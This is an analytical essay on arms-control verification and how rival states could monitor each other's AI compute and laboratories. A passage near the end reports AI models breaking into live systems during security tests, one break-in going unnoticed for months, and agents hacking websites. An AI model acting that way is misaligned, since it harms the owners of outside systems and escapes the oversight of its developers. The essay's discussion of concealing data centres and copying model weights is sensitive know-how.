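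On 19 November 2026 Trump, Putin and Xi Jinping, the Chinese president, met in Shenzhen and promised talks on reducing nuclear risks. Their statement contained no limits on weapons and no steps towards any (Arms Control Association, *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction*, 2026). According to Hilotin's *'No winners in nuclear war'* (2026), it also set no deadline or format for the talks.

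The three governments are still a long way from discussing inspectors. Trump said that morning that he had asked China to stop building nuclear weapons. He said the Chinese asked in reply whether he would cut 2,000 of his own, which he called hard to do. Xi did not repeat China's usual demand that the United States and Russia make deep cuts before it will negotiate. China may be becoming more flexible, or Xi may have left the demand out because his speech was short.

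## When a state gains by letting inspectors in

A government that admits inspectors gives up some of its secrets, so it needs something worth more in return. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, by Coe and Vaynman, uses a mathematical model of two rival states to work out how large that return must be. The model shows when spying is enough to support an agreement, when inspectors are also needed, and when no amount of inspection will help.

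### The bargain

In the model, one state, the arming state, could build a new weapon, and the other, the monitor, wants to prevent it. They also disagree about something else, such as territory. In each period the monitor either offers a way of sharing it or invades, imposes sanctions or builds up its own forces. Coe and Vaynman treat the last three as a single move, conflict, because each is expensive and protects the monitor's relative strength. The arming state decides whether to admit inspectors, whether to accept any offer and whether to work on the weapon.

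Without a deal, the arming state works on the weapon whenever the likely benefit exceeds the cost. It also keeps inspectors out so that the monitor can't learn anything useful for a conflict, as Coe and Vaynman explain in their online appendix. It isn't trying to hide the work, which the monitor expects anyway.

A deal spares both states the losses from arming or conflict. The monitoring state makes more generous offers as long as it sees no work on the weapon, and withdraws them if it catches the other state cheating. This works only if the other state expects to lose at least as much by cheating as it would gain.

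### When spying is enough

A closed deal, which relies on unilateral monitoring alone, is possible if and only if

δ[λ + τ(1 − λ)]S ≥ −k + δλ(W − V)

The table defines the symbols and gives each a value. The values are invented for illustration.

| Symbol | Meaning | Value |
|---|---|---|
| δ | How much a state values the next period compared with this one | 0.9 |
| λ | Chance that one period's work produces the weapon | 0.2 |
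| k | Cost of one period's work | 0.1 |
| τ | Chance that the monitor detects a period's work that has not yet produced the weapon | To be worked out |
| W | What the arming state can expect once it has the weapon | 8 |
| V | What the arming state can expect if the deal collapses | 3 |
| S | What a deal saves: the total value of the dispute, minus what both states get if the deal collapses | 10 − 5 − 3 = 2 |

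The disputed issues are worth 1 in each period, and each period counts for 90 per cent of the one before, so an endless series of periods is worth 10 in total. Without a deal, these two states end up in conflict, which gives the monitor 5 and the arming state 3, and the other 2 is lost. The monitor prefers conflict to letting its rival arm, which would leave the monitor with about 4.9.

The right-hand side of the formula is the temptation to cheat. It equals the chance of getting the weapon times the improvement the weapon would bring, minus the cost of the work. Here that is 0.9 × 0.2 × (8 − 3) − 0.1 = 0.8.

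The left-hand side is what a cheat can expect to lose. The monitor will offer a reward for compliance of at most S, because a larger one would leave it worse off than having no deal. A cheat loses the reward if the weapon appears, which everyone then sees, or if the monitor detects work that has not yet succeeded. The chance that either happens is λ + τ(1 − λ).

With these numbers the expected loss is 0.36 + 1.44τ, which reaches 0.8 when τ is about 0.31. For a closed deal to be safe, the monitor's spies and satellites therefore have to catch cheating at least roughly three times in ten. If they catch it half the time, the deal is safe.

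How often spies must catch cheating depends heavily on the weapon. If each period's work had a 30 per cent chance of success instead of 20 per cent, they would have to catch it about 56 per cent of the time. The same satellites might therefore give timely warning of a weapon that is slow to develop but not of one that can be developed quickly. The Carnegie Endowment (2020) traces the American standard of timely warning to the arms negotiator Paul Nitze.

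### When inspectors can make up the difference

Suppose the arming state becomes much better at keeping secrets, so the chance that spies catch it cheating falls from 0.5 to 0.1. Its expected loss from cheating is then about 0.5, which is less than the temptation of 0.8, so the closed deal fails.

The arming state's own success leaves it worse off. Under the closed deal it would have received at least 4.5, because a smaller share would not have kept it from arming. Now the monitor can't rely on its promise not to arm and stops rewarding it, so it gets 3. The state would gain by letting inspectors in if they could restore the monitor's confidence without too great a burden.

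Coe and Vaynman prove that if inspectors learned only whether the state was cheating, the two sides could always make a deal, however tempting the weapon. Some level of inspection short of certain detection would be enough. They argue that even a state that reacts slowly to cheating would lose nothing by signing, since it would react just as slowly without a deal.

The proof assumes that each period is short, so a state can do little arming before the monitor responds. With λ at 0.9 in the illustration, the temptation rises to 3.95, while even a cheat who is certain to be caught stands to lose only 1.8. Inspection can't support a deal if the other side could finish the weapon before anyone could act on the inspectors' report.

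Real inspectors also learn things that would help their government in a conflict. Suppose their visits raise what the monitor would get from conflict from 5 to 5.5 and lower what the arming state would get from 3 to 2.8. A deal now saves only 1.7, so the monitor has less to offer as a reward. Inspectors therefore have to raise the chance of detection to about 0.43, rather than just restore the 0.31 that would have been enough for spies.

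An open deal, with inspectors, must also meet a security condition. Slightly rearranged, it is

M + [λW + (1 − λ)V − k/δ] ≤ T

M is what the monitor could get from conflict after the inspections, and T is the total value, 10. The bracketed part is what the arming state could expect if it expelled the inspectors and then started work on the weapon. V is still 3 here, because the inspectors would have left before any conflict began. The deal has to give each state at least as much as that state could get by breaking the deal in this way, and the two amounts cannot add up to more than the total value.

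In the illustration, expelling the inspectors and starting work is worth about 3.9 to the arming state. If M is 5.5, the two amounts add up to 9.4 and a deal is possible. If inspectors catch cheating 60 per cent of the time, the arming state needs about 4.2 to stay honest, which leaves 0.3 for the two sides to bargain over. The arming state gets more than the 3 it would get without a deal, even though it has given away some secrets.

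If the inspectors would learn much more and M rises to 6.5, the two amounts add up to 10.4, so no division can satisfy both states. The monitor would gain more from a conflict in which it used what it had learned than from keeping the deal. Knowing this, the arming state would not let the inspectors in. A deal is possible only if M is no higher than about 6.1.

The model has three outcomes. If spying detects enough, the states make a closed deal. If it does not, but some level of access would detect enough without giving the monitor too great an advantage, they make an open deal. Otherwise, they make no deal.

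The arming state was equally secretive whether M was 5.5 or 6.5. In both cases, better concealment created a need for inspection but did not make inspection more acceptable. It may even make inspection less acceptable, because the less a rival already knows, the more an inspector can reveal. Coe and Vaynman expect inspection to be riskier for a government that conceals most of its affairs than for one whose press already reports them.

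Most real rivals can both arm and monitor. The online appendix covers this case, with similar results, but a deal is harder to reach because access has to be safe enough for both states.

The model also leaves out false alarms, so the monitor may miss cheating but never wrongly detects it. Coe and Vaynman acknowledge that false alarms would make deals harder to sustain, since an honest state might be punished anyway. Iraq's experience suggests this omission is serious, because American officials misread even its attempts to comply.

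### What else inspectors would see

The danger of inspection depends partly on where the evidence is. Coe and Vaynman compare a ban on producing the plutonium or enriched uranium for nuclear bombs with a ban on turning that material into bombs. Production is slow and needs reactors or other large plants, of which there are few, so inspectors would have to visit only a few places. Bomb-making is quick, small-scale work that a state could do at many military bases and pass off as tests of ordinary explosives. Inspectors checking for bomb-making would therefore have to enter far more places that hold unrelated secrets.

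They use the same reasoning to explain the 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran. It provided for close monitoring of reactors and centrifuge plants but not of the military bases where Iran had reportedly tested the explosives for a bomb. The United States would have learned more about Iranian compliance from visits to the bases, but the visits might also have helped it choose targets. They argue that critics who wanted complete access were asking for a deal that Iran could not safely accept.

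Vaynman and the political scientist Tristan Volpe describe the technology itself by two properties, which Daley uses in his article on arms control and AI. *Distinguishability* is how easily an observer can tell a military use from a civilian one. *Integration* is how widely the armed forces and the economy use the technology. A monitor has to look more closely when distinguishability is low, and that closer look reveals more about other things when integration is high.

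Daley repeats an earlier comparison of missiles and biology. A missile silo is large, stays in one place and has no obvious civilian use. A fermenter can make beer, vaccines or biological weapons, and the factory around it may contain valuable processes unrelated to weapons. An inspector therefore has to get close to the fermenter, where he may learn things the company has good reason to protect.

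Arms control has the worst prospects when a technology's military and civilian uses are hard to tell apart and the technology is also in use everywhere. A technology with only one of these problems can still be manageable. Nuclear plants can serve power stations or bombs, but they stand apart from most other military and industrial work, so inspectors can examine them without learning much about a country's tanks or aircraft. Navies and merchants both use ships for many purposes, but a battleship looks different from a cargo vessel, which is partly why the naval treaties could do without inspectors.

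Anti-satellite weapons had both problems by the late 1970s. In talks that began in 1978, Soviet diplomats repeatedly asked to include the American space shuttle in a ban, because a craft that can approach a satellite to repair it can also damage it. The Americans refused. The talks produced no agreement, though the end of détente in 1979 also hurt them. In 1984 the Reagan administration told Congress that no one could verify a comprehensive ban, and that the information revealed by inspections might create an unacceptable risk.

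### Sensors that help both inspectors and spies

Better instruments can make monitoring easier without making the inspected state any safer. In *Better Monitoring and Better Spying*, Vaynman (2021) asks of any new technology whether it improves what a state can see on its own, whether the state using it can show exactly what it has collected, and whether it helps the other state hide things.

Better unilateral monitoring raises τ without giving anyone new access, so it makes closed deals more likely. Vaynman thinks small commercial satellites do this. They may also make inspection less dangerous, because a host loses nothing by showing an inspector the location of a base that anyone can already find in a satellite picture. In the model, that would keep M low.

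Her second question concerns *demonstrable control*, the ability to prove that an instrument collects only what both sides have agreed. She compares a human inspector with a fixed camera. The host can choose where an inspector goes and confiscate his notes, but cannot stop him turning his head or find out what he remembers. With a camera, the two sides can agree in advance where it points and how sharp its images are. The Soviet objections to storing American X-ray images on tape at Votkinsk concerned the same kind of control.

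Some newer sensors are harder for the host to check than a human inspector. A swarm of small drones could track mobile missiles very well, but the host could not be sure where each drone had flown or what it had recorded. To prove the drones had followed the rules, the monitoring state might have to reveal how they and their software worked. Vaynman therefore expects drones to be useful for monitoring without the host's cooperation but to make cooperative monitoring harder to agree on.

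A host might once have known which details to cover before a visit, but if its rival can use AI to combine thousands of harmless-looking details, the host can no longer tell which of them are harmless. The monitor could explain the software to reassure the host, but the same software may have other military uses. Vaynman suggests that rivals build such tools together from the start. She also thinks that negotiators may keep relying on cameras and human eyes, because each side understands fairly well what these can reveal.

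The third question is hard to answer because the same concealment can hide a violation or an unrelated secret. A state that can hide its unrelated secrets risks less by letting inspectors in, but if it can also hide violations, more inspection is needed. In 1979 officials in Washington feared that the Soviet Union had obtained secret details of American reconnaissance satellites and would know how to avoid them. Members of Congress asked whether satellites could still verify the SALT II treaty. The Americans were less sure that they would catch a violation, even though neither the treaty nor the satellites had changed.

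### Judging the danger in advance

Nobody can observe M directly. A historian who says that inspection was too dangerous when talks failed and safe enough when they succeeded has only restated the outcomes. Vaynman wrote in 2021 that her article with Coe had offered only preliminary ideas about when the transparency–security trade-off is severe.

Coe and Vaynman try to avoid this circularity by looking for evidence of what officials believed at the time. Their case is strongest where officials recorded their fears before the outcome was known, as the British Admiralty did in 1932. It is weaker for the Soviet decision of 1986, because the leaders may have decided that inspection was safe only after they wanted an agreement.

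Distinguishability and integration give some protection against hindsight, because an analyst can judge both before any talks begin. The protection is incomplete, since a scholar who scores past technologies already knows which negotiations failed. Both measures also describe the weapon rather than the rivalry. The INF missiles were much the same in 1983 and 1987, but only the later talks produced a treaty. For a convincing test, a researcher would rate several technologies and pairs of states now, predict which could accept inspection, and wait to see whether the predictions were right.

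### Who decides how much is enough

The model assumes that both governments agree on every number in the formula. Since the 1980s, the American political scientist Nancy Gallagher has studied what happens when they disagree. In her dissertation, *The politics of verification and the control of nuclear tests, 1945-1980* (Gallagher 1990), she asked why states agreed on verification for some arms accords and not others. In *Re-thinking the Unthinkable* (Gallagher 2019), she argues that the answer depends on political beliefs, including beliefs about the other side's intentions and the usefulness of nuclear weapons.

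Her history shows how much those beliefs can vary within one country. In the early 1950s a State Department panel under the physicist Robert Oppenheimer recommended verification that would detect major violations without demanding more openness than Moscow could tolerate. Coe and Vaynman later described this same middle ground mathematically. A decade after the panel, Thomas Schelling, Morton Halperin and their colleagues thought satellites and similar means were adequate for limited agreements if they could reveal a serious violation in time. The officials who took office with Reagan in 1981 believed the main danger was an aggressive, untrustworthy Soviet leadership, and that the United States needed superior forces.

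In the model, people with such different views would put different numbers into the same formula. If an official thinks the weapon would be worth 9.5 to the rival instead of 8, the chance of detection he needs rises from 0.31 to about 0.49. A scientist can measure how often a sensor misses an explosion, but nobody can measure what a rival would gain from a weapon it has not built. Gallagher adds that opponents of an agreement often make technical claims that no one can disprove when their real objection is political. Daley puts her position in moderate terms, saying that the evidence limits the range of reasonable answers and the choice among them is political.

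The earliest Soviet–American dispute supports her. In June 1946 the American representative Bernard Baruch proposed an international authority to manage all atomic energy. The argument that followed, according to SIPRI's *Verification*, was about how the controls would relate to the goal of eliminating nuclear weapons rather than how much inspection was necessary, so a better sensor would not have settled it.

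Coe and Vaynman reply that domestic politics is difficult mainly because inspection is usually dangerous. Each state refuses access that would satisfy the other's hawks, so the hawks always have something to complain about. If inspection were safe, governments could offer enough of it to satisfy them. Coe and Vaynman also argue that even people who believe in nuclear superiority should prefer to achieve it as cheaply as possible, so the belief alone does not explain an arms race.

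The INF talks give this reply mixed support. Some American officials had demanded anywhere, anytime inspection hoping that the Soviets would refuse. They would probably have found another objection to safe inspections, as Gallagher's argument implies. But Washington backed away from the demand in 1987, which suggests that such inspections really did endanger its secrets.

The argument about superiority is weaker, because the other state has to accept being inferior, which Moscow would not do in 1964. In the model, the monitor could compensate the inferior state with concessions elsewhere. Real governments find such exchanges hard to arrange, because each fears that if it seems eager for arms control, the other will ask for more in an unrelated dispute (Weisiger 2024, *Obstacles to Renewed Arms Control Negotiations*). An American government would not want to help Russia in Ukraine in exchange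 for a nuclear treaty, for example.

Weisiger argues that the problem of safe monitoring matters only once rivals are open to a deal in principle, and that the great powers were not open to one. The end of New START fits his view fairly well, because Washington and Moscow let the treaty expire even though both had accepted its inspection rules in 2010.

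## What rivals can see of an AI project, and what tighter security would hide

In Coe and Vaynman's model, rivals need inspectors only when satellites, spies and other unilateral monitoring would miss too much cheating. How much a government would miss in AI depends on what it wants to know. Outsiders today can tell fairly well how much compute a foreign developer has, meaning the chips and processing used to train and run models. Finding out what the developer is using the compute for, or how capable its unreleased models are, usually requires someone inside the company or access to its computers.

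### Counting compute from outside

The largest AI data centres are easy to notice. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026), updated on 6 November, ranks the Anthropic–Amazon site at New Carlisle, Indiana, first, with about 1,037 megawatts of power for its computing equipment. Colossus 2 in Tennessee has about 946 megawatts and OpenAI's site at Abilene, Texas, about 824. For comparison, the city of San Diego draws about 800 megawatts on average. Epoch AI, a research institute with no satellites of its own, works largely from commercial images and public documents.

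AI chips give off so much heat that most large sites need cooling equipment outside the building. Analysts count the cooling units and their fans in a satellite picture, estimate how much heat they can remove, and work back to the power the computers can use. They can often check the answer against public records, because American data centres need air-quality permits for their backup diesel generators. At a Google site in Omaha, the method gave a cooling capacity of 210.5 megawatts, almost exactly the figure in a permit, according to Epoch AI's *Methodology*.

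Estimating a data center's power from its visible cooling equipment can also go wrong. Epoch's analysts once mistook the type of cooler at a Microsoft site in Wisconsin and estimated 1.5 gigawatts, far too much for a building of that size. Amazon's standard buildings can hold tens of thousands of chips but have no obvious fans outside. Epoch expects about four in five of its power estimates to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value.

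China publishes fewer useful permits than the United States, but the method still works there. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) follows the construction of a Huawei site in Inner Mongolia. In March 2026, water vapour was rising from one building's cooling towers, while a second building had no vapour and a crane over it. By May, cars were parked outside the second building and its fans appeared as coloured streaks in the pictures, a sign that they were turning. Epoch AI concluded that the building was operating. By August, it estimated the whole site at 170 megawatts, with computing capacity equivalent to 81,000 Nvidia H100 chips.

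Power alone is a poor guide to compute, because some chips do much more computation per watt than others. Horinger has about 18 per cent of Colossus 2's power but only an estimated 7 per cent of its computing capacity, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. An analyst who assumed that both sites used the same chips would credit Horinger with more than twice the computing capacity it has.

Records of chip sales help to correct this. Only a few firms can make the most advanced chips and their memory, so tracing can start with those firms. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, report that Epoch had traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips to the companies that owned them. They think further work could trace most of the rest, leaving perhaps a million unaccounted for. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*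 (2025) argues that even a classified government project has probably bought its chips through traceable channels at some point. This argument is weaker for a country that makes its own chips, because its government may also control the sales records.

Companies also reveal a good deal voluntarily. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, testified that the company would spend $50 billion on compute in 2026, triple the previous year's figure, according to Epoch AI.

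Small sites are much harder to find. Koopmanschap and Barten put the limit of reliable satellite detection at about 10 megawatts, enough for roughly 10,000 H100s. In one test, a program that searched satellite images found every data centre above that size and missed all four below it. These results are for buildings that nobody was trying to hide. A hundred H100s fit in a 12-metre container with ordinary air conditioning, and Koopmanschap and Barten do not rule out a government hiding a site with 10,000 to 100,000 chips. Such a site would need its own power supply or a convincing reason for its power lines, but the 2025 edition of *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* notes that a naval reactor can produce a hundred megawatts or more.

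### What the chips are doing

The company that owns a data centre may not be the one using it. SpaceXAI owns Colossus 1, for example, but Epoch AI lists Anthropic as the user. Developers often rent compute under secret contracts, so an analyst may know a building's size to within 40 per cent without knowing whose models run there.

A company could use the same chips to train a new model, run small experiments or answer customers' questions. These jobs draw power in different patterns, so someone with access to the electricity readings might be able to tell them apart. But Scher and Thiergart (2024), in an earlier edition of *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, think this would be difficult if a well-resourced state were trying to disguise the work.

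The analyst can work out an upper limit on the site's computing. Horinger's chips could in theory perform about 1.6 × 10²⁰ operations a second, so in 90 days the site could perform at most about 1.2 × 10²⁷ operations. If a training run needed ten times as many, Horinger could not have done it alone in that time. The limit is weaker if several sites can work on one model together, which Scher and Thiergart expect to become easier.

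ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* argues that the American government cannot know how China uses its compute without better information about who holds the chips. Better ownership records would help to find hidden chips but would not show what known owners do with theirs. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) therefore treats hidden data centres and undeclared work at known ones as separate problems.

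### Judging models that nobody outside has used

A foreign government can learn most about a developer's abilities by using its released models. It can pay for access, test what a model can do and infer something about how it works. Once companies released "reasoning" models, which work through a problem at length before answering, competitors could see that the idea worked. But a subtle improvement in training may leave no visible trace, and a released model shows only what the developer could do some months earlier.

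Outsiders rely heavily on what developers choose to tell them about newer models. According to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026), Anthropic disclosed in August 2026 that it had an unreleased model more capable than its Claude Mythos 5. It did so in a 186-page report on the risks of its models, so any rival government could learn about the unreleased model without spying.

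Published research shows which problems interest a laboratory, but the laboratory can withhold its best results. Sometimes a lack of publications is also informative. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that American journals had stopped publishing on nuclear fission and inferred that the Americans were working on a bomb. Hiring also gives hints. A company that recruits a dozen chip designers is probably designing a chip, but job advertisements do not show whether the project is going well.

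Leaks can be much more specific. Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China’s AI Hardware Claims* examines a leaked transcript in which Liang, of the Chinese developer DeepSeek, discusses the company's computing infrastructure and how it trains its models. The newsletter checks his claims against technical papers and supply-chain data. An intelligence agency would have to do the same, because people also exaggerate in private.

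Human sources and network intrusion are the best ways to answer the second and third questions. An employee may know what last week's training run was for and how the model did in its tests. An intruder might copy the documents that record this, or even the model weights. A government that had the weights could test the model's abilities directly. But, as with the U-2 photographs, it could not easily publish the evidence to accuse the developer's government of breaking an agreement.

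### RAND's five security levels

*Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by the American research institute RAND, ranks defences against such theft in five levels. Each level corresponds to the strongest attacker it should usually stop.

| Level | Attacker | Rough size of the operation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs | One person, several days, up to $1,000 |
| 2 | Professional hackers looking for easy targets | One person, several weeks, up to $10,000 |
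| 3 | Criminal groups and disloyal employees | Ten people, several months, up to $1 million |
| 4 | Leading state agencies on ordinary operations | 100 people, a year, up to $10 million |
| 5 | The most capable states on their top priorities | 1,000 people, several years, up to $1 billion |

The operation sizes for level 3 apply to an outside group. An employee has far less money but already has access. A hardened AI laboratory, one that can resist a capable foreign intelligence service, would need at least level 4. Even level 5, as RAND defines it, means only that a system could plausibly stop most of the attacks.

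*Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) extended the scale from weights to the techniques and know-how that make models better or cheaper. Weights are easier to protect because they are files that a developer can keep on a few guarded servers. The 2024 scale bans them from laptops from level 2. A developer cannot confine an idea in the same way, because its researchers have to discuss it, write it down and turn it into code.

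Some of the most valuable ideas in AI are short. Experts at a RAND workshop said that someone could have given away the attention mechanism, the central idea of the transformer design behind today's language models, in an overheard phone call or a chat at a party. The 20 experts in the study considered human sources the greatest threat. This is informed opinion rather than measurement, but the reasoning is convincing, because a spy can remember a short idea and pass it on without smuggling out a file.

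The main defence is to divide the work so that few people know all of it. At level 4, the developer would also shield rooms against stray radio signals, restrict foreign travel and review what employees post online. Level 5 would end remote work on the most sensitive ideas and might require researchers to live on site. Nobody could work in more than one of the most sensitive groups. That rule would be a serious handicap in a field where researchers often make progress by combining ideas, and the experts disagreed about whether the protection justified it.

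A developer may therefore protect its weights much better than its ideas. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues give the example of a company at level 4 for weights and level 2 for insights. A rival could not steal the model but might learn how the company had trained it. With that knowledge and an estimate of the company's compute, the rival could make a reasonable guess at what the model could do.

### How secure the laboratories are in late 2026

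In May 2025 Lisa Thiergart, who co-leads an industry group working towards level 5, estimated informally that most leading laboratories were finishing level 2 and moving into level 3. She thought that a few might have begun some level 4 measures and that some were well behind. She added that none of this was publicly stated anywhere (Thiergart, 2025, *Security*). Her job is to persuade companies to spend more on security, so she may be inclined to see weaknesses, but she also talks to their security staff.

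The companies have improved their security since then, and they had new reasons to do so in the summer of 2026. On 30 July Anthropic reported three incidents in which its models had broken into real computer systems during security tests. The models were running without their usual safeguards, and an outside contractor's test environment had been connected to the internet by mistake, according to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). OpenAI had disclosed a similar incident days earlier.

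eSecurity Planet's *Anthropic Tightens Claude Security After Agents Access Live Systems* (2026) lists real-time monitoring, stronger isolation of test environments and stricter controls on training among Anthropic's changes. The company also set new rules for outside testers and moved 150 product engineers to work mainly on security. It planned an independent review with METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, according to ITPro's *Anthropic resumes model testing after recent cyber incidents*. METR had already reviewed OpenAI's incident.

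These measures are mainly meant to contain models, but better monitoring and isolation would also hinder the human thieves that RAND's levels address. The incidents are also some evidence of how well Anthropic was watching. The office of US Representative Casar pointed out in a letter to the company that the earliest break-in happened in April and went unnoticed for about three months. Anthropic began looking through its records only after OpenAI's disclosure. A company that misses its own model attacking outsiders might also miss a careful spy, though the test environment was not part of Anthropic's most protected systems.

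Anthropic has admitted that its checks before release did not lead it to expect such serious misbehaviour. Its *Frontier Safety Roadmap* lists preventing theft and sabotage among the areas where the company must improve "quickly and dramatically". Both admissions are useful, but neither gives the company's security level on RAND's scale.

If the leading laboratories have gained a full level since Thiergart's estimate, most are at about level 3 or entering level 4 as of late 2026. A leading intelligence agency could probably still get into many of them. Probably no laboratory has reached level 5, because RAND expects the necessary buildings and staff vetting to take years.

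### What hardening would close

Suppose a developer did reach level 5 for both its weights and its ideas. A foreign government's sources would change roughly as follows.

| Source | What it shows best | After hardening |
|---|---|---|
| Satellite pictures and power supply | The size of large sites and when they start work | Almost unchanged |
| Chip sales and customs records | How many chips a company or country has | Almost unchanged |
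| Company statements | Spending and some unreleased models | Open only as far as the developer chooses |
| Published research | Methods and interests | Much reduced |
| Released models | What the developer could do some months ago | Open while the developer sells access |
| Hiring | The general direction of work | Partly open |
| Human sources | Purpose, methods and test results | Fewer sources, each knowing less |
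| Network intrusion | The same, and possibly the weights | Mostly closed |

Tighter security would barely affect rivals' ability to count a developer's compute, but it would close most of the ways to learn what the compute is for. Customers could still use the released models, but Thiergart considers it an open question whether a developer at security level 5 could offer its models to the public. If it could not, foreign governments would lose the best evidence they can legally get of what the developer can do.

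A rival that knew how much compute a developer had could then infer less and less about capability. According to Brass-Gershovich and colleagues, better methods halved the compute needed for a given level of performance about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. At that rate, a developer with two years of secret improvements could do as much with one chip as its rival would expect from eight. Epoch's estimates of a site's power are usually within a factor of 1.4, a much smaller error. The real gap would probably be less than eightfold because the rival's own researchers would discover some of the same improvements, though the rival would not know how many they had missed.

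### Silos, mobile missiles and software

Like a missile silo, a large data centre takes a long time to build and cannot move, and a satellite can find it without anyone's permission. But satellite images cannot show what its chips are working on, just as they could show how many silos there were but not how many warheads were inside.

An AI project can also move, like a mobile missile, when its developer sends the files to another data centre, but satellites can't see the transfer as they could see a missile truck. The chips stay in place, so a rival that has lost track of the project still knows roughly how much compute the project could use.

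The comparison with missiles fails in two ways. First, a developer can simply copy a model's weights, whereas a country that wants another missile has to build one. Destroying every SS-20 eliminated the weapon, but deleting a model from one data centre does not eliminate it if a copy exists elsewhere. Second, running a copy takes far fewer chips than training the model did, so a copy could run at a site too small to spot by satellite.

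The other difference is that a silo has no civilian use. The same cluster can answer customers' questions or help to plan a cyberattack, and it will look the same from above. A sighting of a banned SS-20 missile would have proved a violation, but a picture of a new data centre would do so only if the agreement limited data centres or chips themselves, including those that companies use for ordinary business.

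## Whether hardened AI laboratories would push states towards inspection

Suppose the leading American and Chinese AI developers become so secure that neither government can tell whether the other country's largest data centres are being used to answer customers' questions or to train a model that could break into its own military networks.

A government in this position has to prepare for dangers it cannot rule out, which is why it might want inspectors. In an invented example, an American official thinks there is a one in five chance that China is close to a dangerous advance. An emergency programme to match it would cost $50 billion, and being caught unprepared would cost $400 billion. Doing nothing has an expected cost of $80 billion, so she recommends the programme, although it will probably prove unnecessary. If inspectors could reliably warn her in time, the United States would start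 the programme only when it had to, and the expected cost would be $10 billion, which is $40 billion less than starting the programme now.

Chinese officials might reach a similar figure, and each government could then give up some of its own secrecy in exchange for warning from the other. Daley's article on arms control and AI centres on a bargain of this kind. Both countries would keep developing AI, but each would declare in advance any training run above an agreed amount of computing. This would restrain them less than a cap on what AI can do, but it would make surprise less likely.

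### Gates and cables

Strong security would also make a laboratory easier to inspect in one respect. A developer at RAND's highest security level would probably keep its best models at a few guarded sites with few data connections. Inspectors could count the chips that arrived at the gate and monitor the data that left through the cables, much as the Americans watched the exits at Votkinsk. They could not do the same at a laboratory whose staff work from home and rent computers from several companies, because it would have no single entrance to monitor.

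The cables matter because a model is easy to copy. One with a trillion weights, stored at one byte each, takes up a terabyte, which a thief or a cheating developer could send through a 10-gigabit-per-second connection in about 13 minutes. If the site's only connection carried one megabit a second, the copy would take about 93 days. That connection could serve only about 300 customers at once if each received 400 characters a second. The limit would therefore suit a site that trained models but not one that sold access to them.

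However, a banned missile had to leave the Votkinsk factory to be of any use, whereas a developer can train and use a model without moving it. Inspectors also have no outward measurement, like the length of a missile stage, to tell a permitted model from a forbidden one. Inspectors at the gate could check the number of chips and make it harder to move a model to a secret site, but they would need instruments inside to find out what the chips were doing.

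### Other responses to secrecy

The Cold War record suggests that states respond to secrecy first with more spying rather than with inspection. Eisenhower approved the U-2 eight months before he proposed Open Skies. Spy satellites followed, and American inspectors did not reach Soviet missile bases until 1988. A government shut out of a hardened AI laboratory would probably also begin by recruiting more agents and attacking more networks.

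This solution may not work as well for AI. The U-2 and the satellites succeeded because bombers and silos were large and stood in the open. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025), a report from the University of Oxford's Martin AI Governance Initiative, argues that unilateral monitoring is of limited use for computing, because one state cannot reliably learn the details of another's computations. But AI may also make spying more effective. The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* reports that OpenAI has acknowledged that its autonomous agents hacked into websites, including an Australian government data portal. A government that expected such tools to get past a laboratory's defences would have less reason to bargain for access.

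It might also decide to race. The official in the example recommends her $50 billion programme because she cannot see what China is doing. Chinese officials would notice the new data centres and might start a programme of their own, which would seem to confirm her fears. The American Air Force did much the same in 1956, when it asked for extra B-52s to match Soviet bombers that did not exist.

An expensive race can eventually make inspection more attractive, because each side would save more by ending the race. But the United States and the Soviet Union raced for decades before they accepted inspectors, so an AI race might be over before the cost persuaded anyone.

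Since a government would know where a large data centre was, it could instead threaten to cut the power lines or attack the computers unless the owner stopped a suspected project. The owner might then admit inspectors to show that the suspicion was wrong. But the threat would also make inspectors more dangerous to admit, because they would see the transformers, cooling pumps and guards, which could help the government plan an attack. Saddam Hussein had a similar fear about inspectors in his palaces. Threats are therefore more likely to lead to inspection if inspectors can work without learning how to damage the site.

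### A leader with something to lose

Daley's own strongest reservation is that the leading country may have reason to refuse inspection. If a large enough lead in AI would give one state lasting dominance, a warning would help its rival catch up, and the leader would lose that dominance. In the example, the leader would refuse inspection if it valued concealment at more than the $40 billion that inspection would save it. Daley adds that some nuclear agreements depended partly on each side accepting parity and its own vulnerability, and that an AI race may offer no similar basis for restraint.

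The best reply is that secrecy also hides who is leading. In 1960 American analysts could not rule out a large Soviet missile force that turned out not to exist. If American and Chinese laboratories were both hardened, each government would have to consider that it might be behind. Both might then want warning, even if one would have refused inspection had it known it was ahead.

American officials sound confident of their country's lead in late 2026. On 20 November Scott Bessent, the Treasury secretary, said that China was probably many years behind in chips and that the American laboratories' lead was the best defence against dangerous Chinese models, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, an American research organization, told the same newspaper that Trump's confidence in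 the lead gave him more freedom to hold talks on AI. That may be true of talks, which reveal little, but showing a rival how far ahead it was would be a much bigger step for a country confident of its lead.

### Company secrets

The most valuable AI secrets in the United States belong to private companies. In 1987 American officials worried that Soviet inspectors would learn industrial processes in military factories, but the Soviet Union did not compete with those factories for customers. Chinese developers do compete with OpenAI and Anthropic, so an inspector who learned a training method could help a rival company as well as a rival army.

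The INF Treaty allowed inspections at the fenced-off Hercules plant in Utah even though it was privately owned. Daley proposes national laws requiring laboratories and cloud companies to keep records that nobody could alter unnoticed. A jointly run technical office would receive only specified parts of those records and ask for managed access if something looked wrong.

Some companies might even gain from inspection. The United States restricts exports of advanced chips to whole countries because it cannot check how buyers use them. Baker and colleagues, in their 2025 study of AI verification, argue that reliable checks on use could replace some of these bans and let American firms sell more. That gives chip makers a good reason to support inspection, but it is a weak reason for the developers whose models inspectors would check.

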